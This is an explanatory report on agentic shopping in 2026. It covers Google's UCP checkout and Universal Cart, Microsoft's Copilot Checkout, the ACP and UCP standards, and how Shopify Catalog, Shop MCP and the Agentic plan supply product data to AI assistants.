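That feature works without messages between Google's system and the shop's. A shopper picks a product and a target price, and Google sends an alert if the price falls that far. The shopper checks the details and presses "Buy for me". According to Google's help page, an AI agent then visits the merchant's website, confirms the price and pays with Google Pay. If the price has gone up, the agent does not buy. It also cannot use promo codes or loyalty rewards, both of which UCP was meant to handle.

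UCP checkout reached shoppers in February 2026, but Shopify's merchants did not yet offer it. In her annual letter, Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and commerce business, named Etsy and Wayfair as the first retailers to do so, according to The Keyword's *Google rolls out UCP-powered checkout inside AI Mode and Gemini*. Digital Commerce 360's *Google expands AI Mode ecommerce tools* (2026) reported on 13 February that connections with Shopify, Target and Walmart were still only planned. Rijo later wrote that Target and Walmart had switched on checkout on 11 January, the day of the announcement. The February report was written closer to the events and suggests that Rijo mistook the announcement for the launch.

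On 2 March, Google published a help page for merchants, their first central guide to the feature. Google also added carts, live catalogue searches and account linking that month, according to The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart*. In May, Rijo reports, Google extended UCP checkout from AI Mode to ordinary search results. Shoppers no longer had to choose a conversational search to see the button.

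On 20 May, Google announced a cart that works across retailers. It also announced that checkout would come to Canada and Australia "in the coming months" and to the UK later. Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) named two Shopify merchants that would soon offer parts of the new checkout, the cosmetics brand Fenty and the shoe brand Steve Madden. It did not mention Monos, Gymshark or Everlane. They may have joined without publicity, but the January list is not evidence that they did.

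The date of the first sale by a Shopify merchant through UCP checkout is unclear. The companies announced brands that would take part "soon", and later lists often refer only to "Shopify merchants". In September, the software vendor WebPlanex still described the Google channel as in early access, for eligible stores and US shoppers (*How Shopify Agentic Storefronts Turn AI Chats Into Sales*). A vendor's blog is weak evidence on its own, but Google's merchant page also limited the feature to selected merchants.

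### Google's Universal Cart

Universal Cart holds products from several retailers within Google Search and the Gemini app. Google controls it, and it is separate from the multi-shop cart of the same name that Shopify offered AI developers in 2025. Google promised a US launch in the summer of 2026 in *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop*. The cart launched on 15 October, when Ganapathy (2026) described it as a help with holiday shopping in *An intelligent new shopping cart*.

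A shopper can save a suitcase from one shop and a pair of shoes from another, then leave both in the cart for weeks. Google watches for price drops and restocks. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Universal Cart Launches In Google Search* that the cart applies available promo codes automatically. It also checks the shopper's Google Wallet to suggest which card to use and can warn that two products do not work together.

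The launch retailers were Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart, Wayfair and what Schwartz calls "many Shopify merchants". Neither company said how many. The two items in the example are still separate sales, each with its own confirmation and customer service.

Shoppers can pay on the store's own website instead of on Google, through a one-way handoff described in *Google's Universal Cart Is Live* (Southern, 2026). Google had prepared for this in September by adding a cart-transfer setting and checkout tests to Merchant Center (Southern, 2026, *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site*). The handoff suits merchants who want to show buyers matching products or sign them up for a newsletter, but it adds a step at which buyers may give up.

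Online shops often use retargeting, which means advertising to people who have left something in a cart. According to MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026), Google's shared cart would change retargeting and where the data is held. If someone saves a Monos suitcase in Google's cart without ever visiting the Monos website, Google knows about it but Monos may not, so Monos might have to rely on Google to reach that shopper.

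### Who could use it in late 2026

Canada, Shopify's home country, got Google's checkout on 4 November. *Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers* (Toneguzzi, 2026) lists Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart, Simons and select Shopify merchants as the first sellers. Google supported the launch with a survey of 1,057 Canadians, in which 59% of holiday shoppers said they planned to use an AI tool to help them shop. That figure covers people looking for gift ideas or comparing prices, so it is weak evidence of how many would pay inside a chat.

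By 1 December, Google had also updated its help page for AI Mode to include retailers in Australia and India. *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026) compared the new text with the old. One sentence on the page listed retailers in the United States, Australia and India, while another also included eligible merchants in Canada and the UK. This left the UK's status unclear, and the UK was missing from the 21 countries and regions where Google offered shopping help in Gemini.

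Ordinary Shopify merchants already had a simpler option, which sends a shopper straight from a Google listing to the checkout page of the merchant's store. Google's *Add a checkout link for your products* lists 15 countries for this feature. The old and new features are easy to confuse because both put a shortcut to checkout on a product listing.

| Google feature | Where the purchase happens | Who can offer it |
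|---|---|---|
| Checkout link | The merchant's own checkout page | Shopify merchants with valid checkout links in 15 countries |
| Agentic checkout (November 2025) | The merchant's website, with Google's agent placing the order | Selected US merchants that accept Google Pay |
| UCP checkout (February 2026) | AI Mode, Gemini and Google Search | Selected merchants, first in the United States |

Google plans to widen access in 2027 by offering a simplified UCP connection in Merchant Center, which would let more retailers turn on checkout from their own accounts, according to *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026). In December 2026, a small Shopify merchant could prepare its product data and apply, but had no guarantee of getting the checkout button. Google Cloud's customer story about Shopify, however, says that AI Mode now lets Shopify merchants sell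 directly, and doesn't mention selection.

### What each side gains

Google gains products that people can buy without leaving its services. It already had 60 billion listings, according to *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026), but a listing normally sends the shopper elsewhere to pay. Working with Shopify means Google doesn't have to connect to small shops one by one. When more people buy through Google Pay, Google can also see more clearly which searches and ads lead to sales.

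The deal gives Shopify's merchants a place in the search engine that many of their customers already use, and perhaps gives Shopify more payments to process. Google was already a supplier to Shopify, which has run its infrastructure on Google Cloud since 2018 and uses Gemini among the models behind Sidekick, its AI assistant for merchants.

Google's main argument to merchants is that a shorter checkout will reduce abandoned carts. That is plausible, particularly on a phone, where typing an address and card number is tedious. But Google's launch posts include no comparison of completed purchases with and without UCP. Some of the sales made this way would probably have happened on the merchant's website anyway, where the merchant would have learned more about the buyer.

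### Direct Offers and control over placement

Google also sells advertising in the places where it recommends products. Its Direct Offers ads, for instance, show retailers' discounts to people shopping in AI Mode. In Google's example, someone asks for a stylish rug that is easy to clean and will survive frequent dinner parties. Google first finds suitable rugs. If a retailer has set up a discount in its Google Ads campaign, Google may then show that offer, such as 20% off, with the label "Sponsored deal".

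The retailer sets the discount, and Google uses AI to determine when to show it. Google planned to add bundles and free shipping later. It said Shopify merchants were helping to shape the pilot, along with Petco, e.l.f. Cosmetics, Samsonite and Rugs USA. In May it announced that shoppers would soon be able to buy directly from these offers and from shopping ads on YouTube if the brand had adopted UCP. Shopifreaks' *Google adds Business Agent chatbot ads and expands in-search checkout* (2026) reported six days later that Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal already had checkout in Direct Offers.

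A merchant could therefore pay for the ad, give up 20% of the price and complete the sale on Google's screen. That might be worth it if the buyer would otherwise have chosen another shop, but the ad and the discount are wasted if the buyer was about to choose that merchant's rug anyway. Only Google can see enough of the conversation to judge which was more likely, and it earns money from the ad.

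UCP leaves the choice and order of recommended products to Google, so it does not limit this power. Google says it shows the products most relevant to the search, and it has good reason to do so, since shoppers who get poor suggestions can go to Amazon or ChatGPT. None of the launch documents shows that Google ranks advertisers or UCP merchants higher in its unpaid results. But even a neutral ranking could favour the merchants Google has selected for checkout, if shoppers prefer a suitcase they can buy with one button over an equally good one on another website.

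Constantin reports that the European Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Of that, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. Constantin sees the ruling as the reason Google's expansion plans for Universal Cart leave out the EU. The case was not about UCP, and retailers are still the sellers in Google's checkout, but the ruling shows that the worry about Google's control of shopping results has some basis.

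Google announced a Merchant Center tool in May that compares a brand's visibility in its AI products with that of similar brands. Shopify's page for Agentic Storefronts shows merchants how they perform across AI channels and which searches they rank for, and suggests improvements to their product data. A luggage maker could use these tools to notice that its suitcases had stopped appearing, but it would still depend on Google to show them again.

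## The Microsoft deal: selling in Copilot

Shopify merchants could start selling in Microsoft's AI assistant more easily than in Google's. Google selects the shops that can show a "Buy" button, while Microsoft said it would enrol Shopify merchants automatically unless they opted out. Copilot Checkout started on Copilot.com in the United States on 8 January 2026, and Microsoft planned to extend it to its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and its browser Edge.

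In Microsoft's example, a shopper hosting a dinner party asks Copilot for a dress, compares three, asks follow-up questions and buys one. The first sellers included Urban Outfitters, Anthropologie, Ashley Furniture and Etsy's independent sellers. The first Shopify merchants Shopify named were Keen and Pura Vida.

### Three ways into Copilot Checkout

Merchants could join through PayPal, Stripe or Shopify, but had to apply if they used PayPal or Stripe. According to Microsoft's guide for merchants, PayPal's connection, Store Sync, makes a shop's products available to Copilot. When someone buys, PayPal communicates with Copilot and handles the payment, while the merchant's own system confirms the price and shipping.

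For purchases through Stripe, Microsoft fills in the checkout screen using a direct link to the company, which acts as the intermediary between Microsoft and the seller, according to Tech Edition's *Stripe supports in-chat shopping through Microsoft Copilot*. Stripe supplies a payment token, so Copilot does not see the buyer's card details.

Microsoft said it would enrol Shopify's merchants after an "opt-out window", but did not say when the window would close. Merchants did not have to apply or build a connection. PPC Land called this an aggressive way to distribute the feature, because it could bring in millions of product listings without a decision from each merchant.

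Shopify's route also puts the merchant's own checkout inside Copilot. Mani Fazeli, a vice-president of product at Shopify, described it as "the merchant's checkout powered by Shopify". If a shopper buys a pair of Keen shoes, Shopify's software calculates the tax, checks for fraud and processes the payment. The order then appears in Keen's Shopify admin, labelled as coming from Copilot.

However, Shopify's *How agentic commerce works* calls this a "streamlined" checkout and says that how far a merchant's customisations carry over varies by AI platform. A gift-wrapping option that a shop has added to its website checkout may therefore be missing in Copilot. Merchants can turn off direct checkout for Copilot and send buyers to their own store instead.

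Microsoft promised that merchants would also keep the customer relationship. "It is their data, it is their relationship," Kathleen Mitford, a Microsoft vice-president, said in GeekWire's *Microsoft launches Copilot Checkout, joining the AI shopping race*. But the conversation takes place on Microsoft's service, just as Gemini conversations take place on Google's. PPC Land noted that Microsoft had not explained how returns, disputes and fraud claims would work for purchases that begin in a chat.

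### The earlier connection through Checkout Kit

Microsoft started a merchant programme for Copilot in April 2025, PPC Land reports. By that August, Copilot was using a new version of Shopify's Checkout Kit, according to a transcript of Shopify's investor call published by Equibles. With the kit, Microsoft did not have to rebuild each Shopify store's checkout.

Shopify described the January launch as an update to its Microsoft integration, although it also called the embedded checkout "new". Neither company explained what had changed in the underlying software. The clearest change was commercial. Microsoft now had a named checkout service that enrolled Shopify's merchants automatically and was also open to shops that did not use Shopify.

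### How ACP and UCP differ

Three days before the UCP announcement, Microsoft wrote in its launch post that it was "adopting open standards like the Agentic Commerce Protocol" (ACP), the rival to UCP. This wording did not exclude other standards.

Both standards give an AI application a predictable way to place an order with a shop, but they came from different kinds of company. A chatbot maker and a payments company wrote ACP, which PPC Land says is meant to let agents complete purchases without changes to a merchant's back-end systems. UCP's developers started from the differences between shops' checkouts, and Handa summarized the resulting design principle as "One protocol cannot force one workflow."

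The tasks Shopify listed for UCP at launch reflect that principle. A buyer should be able to use discounts and loyalty details, choose how often a subscription renews, and accept special terms such as a final sale or a pre-order date.

| | ACP | UCP |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Developers | OpenAI and Stripe | Shopify and Google, with several retailers |
| Scope | Purchases through AI agents | Product search, carts, checkout, payment and order updates, with room for other industries |
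| Checkout | In Copilot, a Microsoft screen filled in through Stripe | The AI application's own screen, the merchant's embedded page, or a link to the shop |
| Role in Copilot | Orders through Stripe | Product data from merchants and, according to Shopify, checkout for its merchants |

A shopper buying a dress with one price and ordinary delivery might not notice which standard Copilot was using. The standard matters more for a sofa that needs a delivery date, because UCP lets the shop's own page take over, and Shopify already had such a page working inside Copilot.

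ACP was introduced with in-chat purchases in ChatGPT. OpenAI and Stripe planned to keep developing the standard after ChatGPT moved those purchases to merchants' websites, according to The Keyword's *Shopify ChatGPT agentic storefront launch*.

### Which standard carries Shopify's orders

In January 2026, neither Microsoft nor Shopify said publicly which standard Copilot used for Shopify orders. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Bringing a Shopping Experience to its Copilot Assistant* reported that Copilot Checkout used ACP, without distinguishing between the three routes. The Decoder's *Microsoft and Stripe bring shopping checkout directly into Copilot chat* also named ACP, but described a service that ran on Stripe.

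Those reports are weak evidence about Shopify. Microsoft had mentioned ACP in its instructions for joining Copilot Checkout, just before telling merchants outside Shopify to apply. Shopify linked UCP only to Google and called the Copilot feature an embedded checkout. *Agentic Commerce on Shopify*, a guide by the web agency CQL, also lists Checkout Kit for Copilot and UCP for Google.

Shopify's description had changed by 21 April. In Microsoft's *Win across all three eras of the web* (2026), Fazeli referred to "UCP-enabled checkout in chat for eligible sellers". Shopify's own guide now says that UCP powers Copilot Checkout for eligible merchants. The best answer for late 2026 is therefore that Copilot Checkout uses UCP for these merchants, though this relies on Shopify's statements. Microsoft published Fazeli's statement, but its merchant guide does not describe the messages that pass between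 Copilot and a Shopify store, so outsiders cannot use the guide to confirm the claim.

The older and newer descriptions may be consistent. UCP's embedded checkout was developed from Checkout Kit, so Microsoft could have moved to UCP while showing shoppers much the same page. Neither company has said when the change took place or whether it replaced all of the earlier connection.

Microsoft also began using UCP for product data. From 21 April, any US merchant could upload a UCP-ready feed, a structured list of products, to Microsoft Merchant Center. The feed gives each product's unique ID, any safety warnings, and whether a shopper can buy it in the chat. Merchants add their return policy and customer service details separately. This information helps Copilot describe and recommend a product, but uploading a feed does not by itself let Copilot sell it.

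Shopify's merchants did not need to prepare these feeds because their product data came from Shopify Catalog. The data passed through Microsoft's own commerce interface, so part of the connection did not use the shared standard.

MediaPost's *Microsoft Teams With Target, Expands 'UCP' For Loyalty* reported that James Murray, who works on product marketing for Microsoft's generative AI, also demonstrated UCP handling the purchase of a child's toy in Copilot. Three days after the April announcement, Microsoft joined UCP's Tech Council, which gave it a say in the standard it had not mentioned in January.

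### Testing Microsoft's purchase figures

When Microsoft launched Copilot Checkout, it said that shopping journeys involving Copilot led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes than journeys without it. It also said that when shopping intent was present, journeys with Copilot were 194% more likely to end in a purchase.

An increase of 194% means the rate almost tripled. If 2% of comparable journeys ended in a purchase, about 5.9% of journeys with Copilot would (2 × 2.94). Microsoft gave only the percentage increases, so merchants cannot tell how close this example is to the actual rates.

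Both figures come from Microsoft's internal data for August 2025, five months before Copilot Checkout launched, so they cannot measure what the new checkout added. Some Copilot users could already buy through Checkout Kit that August, but Microsoft did not say how many of the purchases took place inside Copilot rather than on a shop's website.

The comparison also mixes Copilot's effect with differences between shoppers. Someone who asks Copilot to compare three dresses may already be closer to buying than someone who is just looking around. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, with or without Copilot, 11% of people who are ready to buy do so within half an hour, and only 1% of casual browsers do. If 35% of Copilot users are ready to buy, but only 20% of other shoppers are, the purchase rates would be:

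- With Copilot: (35% × 11%) + (65% × 1%) = 4.5%.
- Without Copilot: (20% × 11%) + (80% × 1%) = 3%.

The Copilot group would make 50% more purchases per person even though Copilot had changed nobody's mind. That is close to Microsoft's 53%.

Microsoft's second figure seems to address this problem by including only journeys with shopping intent. But Microsoft did not explain how it identified intent, which is stronger in a person choosing a size than in one wondering what to wear. Microsoft also did not make the comparison group clear. PPC Land took it to be sessions without Copilot, but Microsoft did not say whether those sessions also had shopping intent. If they did not, much of the difference would be expected.

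The 30-minute limit could also favour Copilot. PPC Land cites another Microsoft analysis in which customer journeys through Copilot were 33% shorter than ordinary search journeys. If Copilot leads someone to buy a dress this afternoon instead of tomorrow, that adds a purchase to the 30-minute count without increasing the shop's total sales.

A fairer test would randomly choose who gets Copilot's shopping help, then count all purchases by both groups over several weeks. To test the checkout, Microsoft could show everyone the same recommendations and randomly choose who gets the button to pay in the chat. Microsoft's launch post reports neither kind of experiment.

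By contrast, eCommerce Fastlane's *Stripe Sessions 2026* (2026) reported that Walmart's checkout in ChatGPT converted three times worse than Walmart's own website. That comparison has a similar weakness, because people who go directly to the website may be readier to buy, and it covers a different assistant and only one retailer. Still, it measures an actual in-chat checkout, which gives merchants a reason not to treat Microsoft's percentages as a forecast.

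### Brand Agents on Shopify stores

Microsoft launched Brand Agents at the same time. These are AI shopping assistants on the merchant's own website that answer questions in a style suited to the brand, compare products and suggest additional purchases. They were initially for Shopify merchants, who had to join a waiting list and install Microsoft Clarity, a free tool for analysing how people use a website.

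A merchant might want both products. Copilot can introduce Keen to someone who has never visited its website, while a Brand Agent can help only people already there. PPC Land pointed out that merchants using Brand Agents keep direct contact with customers but have to attract their own visitors.

Alexander Del Rossa, a sleepwear shop on Shopify, had a conversion rate more than three times as high in sessions where shoppers used its Brand Agent. In April, when Microsoft extended the product to stores using WooCommerce, it reported an average twofold increase across its customers. Both results compare assisted visits with unassisted ones. A visitor who asks whether pyjamas come in a larger size is probably more interested in buying than one who leaves after a few seconds, so the assistant may account for only part of the difference.

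### Copilot Checkout in late 2026

Copilot Checkout was available in Copilot's US mobile apps by April, but accounts differed on how many shops used it. Windows Central's *Checkout, right in the app?* said that Microsoft had extended the checkout to more than 500,000 merchants, and MediaPost described the same number as participants in the programme. Microsoft itself made the narrower claim that it was "deepening catalog data" to over 500,000 merchants, and a shop can supply product data without offering checkout in the chat.

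Shopify also says that millions of its merchants can appear in Copilot, but only eligible ones can sell there directly. The Paypers reported that thousands of Shopify merchants were active in Copilot that spring, so "automatic enrolment" cannot mean that every Shopify store was already taking orders there.

Microsoft reported that between February and March 2026, the 100,000 largest Shopify merchants in the United States and Canada gained nearly 90% in impression share, their share of the product displays in Copilot's shopping results. It credited the live data from Shopify Catalog for the increase. The April announcement did not include the number of completed orders, so it does not show whether sales also rose.

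Shopify's payment service, Shop Pay, was also available in Copilot by June, and buyers could use it inside a conversation, according to *Shopify Spring '26 Edition*, a guide to Shopify's new features by the agency Digital Suits. Google's instructions directed shoppers in AI Mode and Gemini to Google Pay, while Microsoft had no comparable reason to steer buyers towards its own wallet because it had built Copilot Checkout around other companies' payment services.

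PPC Land reported in January that Microsoft charged merchants nothing to take part, and suggested that advertising might eventually pay for the service. In April, Microsoft introduced Offer Highlights, which add details such as free shipping or in-store pickup to ads in Copilot. Best Buy was among the first retailers to use them. Merchants could therefore pay no checkout fee but still have to compete with ads for shoppers' attention.

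In September, Microsoft still limited Copilot Checkout to English-language merchants selling to US buyers in dollars, though the merchants could be based outside the US. A Canadian Shopify store could sell to someone in Chicago through Copilot, but not to someone in Toronto. Google opened its checkout to Canadian shoppers two months later.

In August, Microsoft also began combining the separate consumer and business versions of Copilot into one app, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform* (2026). The change could put shopping in front of people who use Copilot mainly for work, although they may have little interest in shopping there. At the end of November, PYMNTS's *Big Tech Pushes AI Into Spending, Shopping and Trading* (2026) still described Microsoft as testing how agents could shop and trade.

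## Shopify Catalog and the Agentic plan: supplying the product data

Copilot, ChatGPT and Shopify's Shop app find products in Shopify Catalog, which Shopify compiles from the listings of its merchants and of brands on the Agentic plan. Shopify uses language models to turn the listings into uniform records. It also decides which products qualify and how Catalog's search ranks them.

Shopify gives rough figures for the size of the database. In January it wrote of "billions of products", while EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* reported the company's figure in October as more than 1 billion. Many shops sell the same things, so the larger figure may include every listing and the smaller one only distinct products.

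### How a listing becomes a record

Merchants describe their products however they like. One writes a long description, another gives only a title and a price, and a third puts the brand in the title but leaves the brand field empty. In an engineering post from July 2025, Shopify said this freedom made it easier to open a shop but left the data hard for software to use.

Shopify gives the example of a listing for a "pajama set". A shopper can look at the photos and see that the set is for children. An agent looking for "cotton pajamas for a 6-year-old" needs the age group, material, sizes, price and stock in separate fields. Shopify's system produces them in four steps:

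1. A model places the product in Shopify's taxonomy, a standard tree of categories. Shopify says it has more than 10,000 categories and 1,000 attributes. The pyjamas go under children's sleepwear.
2. The model reads the text and pictures and fills in attributes such as colour, material and brand.
3. The system looks for other listings of the same product and groups them.
4. It combines what it has learned into one record, which stays connected to the price and stock in the merchant's Shopify account.

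In 2025 the system handled more than 10 million product updates and 40 million model calls a day. Commercial models would have cost too much at that volume, so Shopify trained small open models instead. It also trained them to return only the fields each request needs, which cut the typical response time from 2 seconds to half a second.

### Deciding which listings are the same product

One shop lists a protein powder once, with a choice of twelve flavours, while another creates a separate listing for each flavour. Unless the system groups the second shop's listings, an agent may show the buyer twelve results for the same powder.

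In a June 2026 engineering post, Shopify described how it determines whether items within a single shop are versions of one product or different products. Its model has to identify what the buyer is mainly paying for. Chocolate and vanilla protein powder are versions of one product because people buy it for the protein, while blue and green paint are different products because people buy paint for its colour.

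Most shops do not need a model to group their listings, because simple rules or the shop's own page design show which ones belong together. For the rest, Shopify divides the listings into batches of up to 200 similar products. A model identifies the brand and product line of each item, and items that match on both form a group. The model then checks each group for items that do not belong. Shopify added this check because finding a mistake in a proposed group is easier than creating all the groups correctly at once.

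If the system wrongly groups the men's and women's versions of a shoe as one product, a buyer may receive the wrong pair. If it leaves one colour of a jacket out of the group, the buyer may see that colour as a separate product or fail to find it. Shopify sets a minimum standard for avoiding wrong merges, then finds as many correct matches as it can while meeting that standard. This priority is sensible because a duplicate in the results causes less trouble than a return.

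Matching products between shops is harder. In its 2025 post, Shopify described doing this with barcodes, titles and images, and according to its developer documentation, search results can include offers from several merchants. But cross-store grouping was still "the next step" in the June 2026 post, so an agent comparing sellers may not see every shop that stocks an item.

Grouping also has a drawback for merchants. According to the 2025 post, the combined record merges descriptions and specifications from several listings and uses the best pictures. A shop that describes a product carefully could therefore improve a record that also leads buyers to a cheaper competitor.

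### Finding a car seat that fits three across

On an investor call about the second quarter of 2026, Finkelstein used a child's car seat to explain why this data matters, Digital Commerce 360 reported. He said a traditional search engine looks for the words "car seat", while an AI assistant can consider the seat's dimensions and the type of car.

Suppose a parent needs to fit three car seats side by side on a back seat that is 51 inches wide, so each can be at most 17 inches wide. The parent also wants to pay no more than $250 per car seat.

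| What the parent needs | How an agent can check it in Catalog | A search that only matches "car seat" |
|---|---|---|
| A seat for a child | Product category | May also return seat covers and dolls' seats |
| 17 inches wide or less | Technical specifications, if they include the width | Ignores the width |
| $250 or less | Price filter, set to 25000 cents | Ignores the price |
| In stock, with US delivery | Stock and delivery filters | Ignores both |

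A hypothetical $229 seat that is 16.5 inches wide would pass, because three of them take up 49.5 inches. A popular $199 seat that is 18.5 inches wide would fail, because three would need 55.5 inches, but the keyword search might put it first.

Catalog leaves some of this work to the agent. According to Shopify's *Global Catalog MCP*, a guide for developers, the search can filter by only three product attributes: colour, size and intended gender. The agent would have to search for something like "narrow car seat", read the specifications of each result and compare the widths. If a record has no width, the agent has to check the merchant's page or leave the seat out. Whether the seats fit also depends on the shape of the bench and the position of the buckles.

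Finkelstein's comparison is also with an old-fashioned kind of search. Gemini can already make comparisons like this with Google's own Shopping Graph.

### What agents can ask for

Shopify's *About Catalogs* lists three tools. `search_catalog` finds products from a description, `lookup_catalog` retrieves current data on products the agent has already identified, and `get_product` returns the full details of one product.

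In the guide's sample search, an agent looks for black trail running shoes in size 10 or 10.5, under $150, with a rating of at least 4.5. The sample result is a pair reduced from $119.99 to $59.99, listed with a review count of 120, the seller's name and a checkout link. The response also gives an estimated total of 142 matching products.

If the buyer pastes in a link to another pair, the agent can use it to look up those shoes. A single lookup can cover up to 50 products. Once the buyer has settled on a shoe, `get_product` shows which colours are available in the right size. Agents can also search with a picture, with or without words, which helps a buyer who has a photo of a lamp but does not know its name.

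An agent may store prices and stock levels for up to ten minutes, and titles and descriptions for up to 24 hours. A shopper could see an outdated price, but the merchant's checkout calculates the final total. Shopify prohibits developers from harvesting the data in bulk. Developers need consent from Shopify or the merchant to train AI models on the data or build a lasting product database from it.

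Shopify opened Catalog to developers generally in December 2025, but they still needed approval to build on Shopify's agentic tools until 17 June 2026, according to the company's *Agentic commerce for every developer* (2026). From that date, they needed only an API key, a code that identifies the software making a request. Shopify has since dropped the key requirement for ordinary searches, though the agent must still link to its UCP profile.

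The June change matters most to small developers, because ChatGPT and Copilot already had access. Someone building a gift guide can now search the same products without negotiating with Shopify. Shopify claims that AI searches using Catalog convert at twice the rate of those using scraped data.

### Shop MCP

On 13 October 2026 Shopify launched a much larger version of Shop MCP, which lets an agent search Catalog, fill carts and prepare purchases through one connection. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, which UCP also supports. The earlier version, described in Shopify's *Shop MCP*, had a single search tool that returned up to 30 products with links to the shops. The new one has 17 tools, according to Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents*.

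The parent's agent could use it to find the narrow car seat, put three in a cart and open a checkout. According to Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent*, if the parent has signed in with a Shop account, they confirm the total and choose a payment method, and the agent then completes the order. Otherwise, the parent reviews the order and pays on the merchant's checkout page. If the cart also contains a pushchair from another shop, that shop has its own checkout.

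Shop MCP lets developers avoid the restriction that stopped CartAI's agent. They can complete an order without Shopify's permission, but the buyer needs a Shop account, so Shopify is still involved in the sale.

Radar Digital reports that agents can also use Shop MCP to buy from stores that do not run on Shopify. The buyer approves the purchase in the Shop app, and the agent receives the details of a single-use card to enter at the retailer's checkout. UCP normally keeps card numbers away from agents. A single-use card limits the damage if the number leaks, but it requires more trust in the agent than a token does.

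The service does not yet notify an agent when a purchase goes through, so the agent has to keep checking the order's status. A buyer could still be waiting for confirmation after the shop has accepted the order.

### What merchants manage in Agentic Storefronts

If a store and its products meet the rules for Catalog, Shopify includes them automatically. According to Shopify, each product must have a title, a picture and a price above zero, and be available for delivery to the United States or Canada.

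The Agentic Storefronts page in the Shopify admin lists the AI channels that use this data. A merchant can turn off individual channels, or keep its products there without direct checkout, but it cannot withdraw from Catalog itself. A car-seat maker could also use the knowledge base, a set of answers about the business, to tell agents how it handles returns.

Merchants can choose where Catalog gets a product's title, description and price, which helps a shop whose website titles are too short to make sense elsewhere. They can also group product versions themselves. Shopify shows a preview of the data Catalog receives, but warns that AI channels may display it differently.

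### The Agentic plan

A brand on the Agentic plan gets a Shopify account but keeps its online shop on other software, such as Magento or Salesforce. In an interview for Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026), Finkelstein said that for agentic commerce to take off, "consumers need access to all their favorite brands, not just some". He put Shopify's share of US online retail at 12%. By that figure, a catalogue limited to Shopify's merchants would leave out the sellers behind the other 88% of sales.

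Finkelstein also said part of the goal was to show these brands what Shopify can do. The plan fits that goal because a brand can build a complete Shopify store on it, though Shopify's *Online store access with the Agentic plan* says the store stays behind a password until the brand moves to a paid plan.

In January, brands could only join a waitlist for the plan. The Paypers reported that it opened to the public that spring, alongside the wider rollout of Agentic Storefronts. The Keyword's *The Agentic plan* described the rollout as global, and Shopify's New Zealand price list includes the plan.

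Merchants who sign up from New Zealand do not get access to every channel, however. Rancea (2026), in *Is the Shopify Agentic Plan Really Free?*, writes that most of Agentic Storefronts requires a US-based store selling to US customers in dollars. The exceptions are ChatGPT and Copilot, which are open to merchants elsewhere if they sell to US buyers. Rancea's site earns commissions from links to companies such as Shopify, but Rancea is more cautious on this point than Shopify's marketing.

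A brand can supply its data in three ways:

- It can upload a spreadsheet file, which is simple but goes out of date until the next upload.
- It can write software that sends changes to Shopify as they happen.
- It can connect a product information system, the database that many large brands use to manage descriptions and pictures.

The choice affects whether the brand sells goods it no longer has. If its last three car seats sell on its own website on Monday and it doesn't upload a new file until Friday, agents may keep offering those seats until then.

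Akeneo, which makes product information systems, says in its guide *Set up your Shopify store for the Agentic plan* that Shopify also requires every product to link to its page on the brand's existing website, so that buyers can complete checkout. Buyers who use ChatGPT make their purchase on that page. The brand must also set up shipping and tax in Shopify, even if it has already done so in its own shop.

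The plan reaches ChatGPT, Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Gemini, and the Shop app. Rancea also lists Meta, and Modern Retail's January list included Perplexity. Google's separate entry requirements still apply.

The Agentic plan has no subscription fee. Shopify charges US brands from 2.9% plus 30 cents for card processing, or $3.20 on a $100 sale. Its terms also provide for a fee on sales through each channel, but brands can see the rate only in their Shopify admin. Shopify doesn't publish a price for the larger enterprise version.

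The brands in Shopify's January publicity were already Shopify merchants, so their presence in AI channels does not show how many outside brands have joined the Agentic plan. Shopify's AI order totals also do not separate out orders from the plan's users.

### Errors in the data

A model can fill in a missing attribute, such as the width of a car seat, only if the answer is somewhere in the listing. If the merchant gives the wrong width, Catalog may repeat the error.

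The models can introduce errors of their own. In Shopify's 2025 post, an example of title shortening turns "iPhone 16 Pro 256GB Silver" into "iPhone 16", which is a different phone. The example may just be careless, but the same mistake in a real listing would mislead buyers. Shopify tells developers to treat descriptions, specifications and other inferred fields as aids to finding products, not as the merchant's own words. Merchants cannot edit every inferred attribute directly. To correct the others, they have to improve the original listing and hope the model infers them correctly.

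Neither of Shopify's engineering posts gives an overall accuracy rate. For a rough comparison, *Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding* (2026) describes a small model from outside Shopify that extracted attributes from English product text with 85% accuracy. At that accuracy, if a search depended on three attributes and the errors were independent, all three would be right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

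Shopify's models also read images and may do better or worse. The 85% figure depends partly on how answers are scored. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026) found that the scoring method affected reported results more than the choice of model or instructions did. For example, strict scoring might reject "navy blue" when the expected answer is "navy", while looser scoring would accept it.

### Ranking and control of the index

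Shopify says each AI channel decides which products to show and in what order. The channel does control its final answer, but its agent can choose only from the products Catalog returns. A search returns ten products unless the agent asks for more, and at most 1,000. Shopify calls the results of browsing a shop a "ranked subset", and developers who want a different ranking have to build their own. A product may therefore be missing from the answer because Catalog ranked it too low for the agent to see, or because the agent saw it and left it out.

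Merchants can see which searches they rank for, but little about why. Shopify's general guidance lists price, stock, delivery, data quality and "trust signals" as things agents may consider, but not how much each counts. A merchant that drops from third to thirtieth could therefore rewrite its product descriptions without knowing whether they caused the drop.

*Merchant products no longer appearing in Shopify Catalog API*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, described a French merchant whose products had all vanished from search results. The products were active and in stock, and the merchant had not changed the store's settings. The developer who reported the problem tried different searches and removed the delivery and stock filters, but still found nothing. Shopify's rule about delivery to North America might explain the absence, but the developer could not confirm this from the search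 results.

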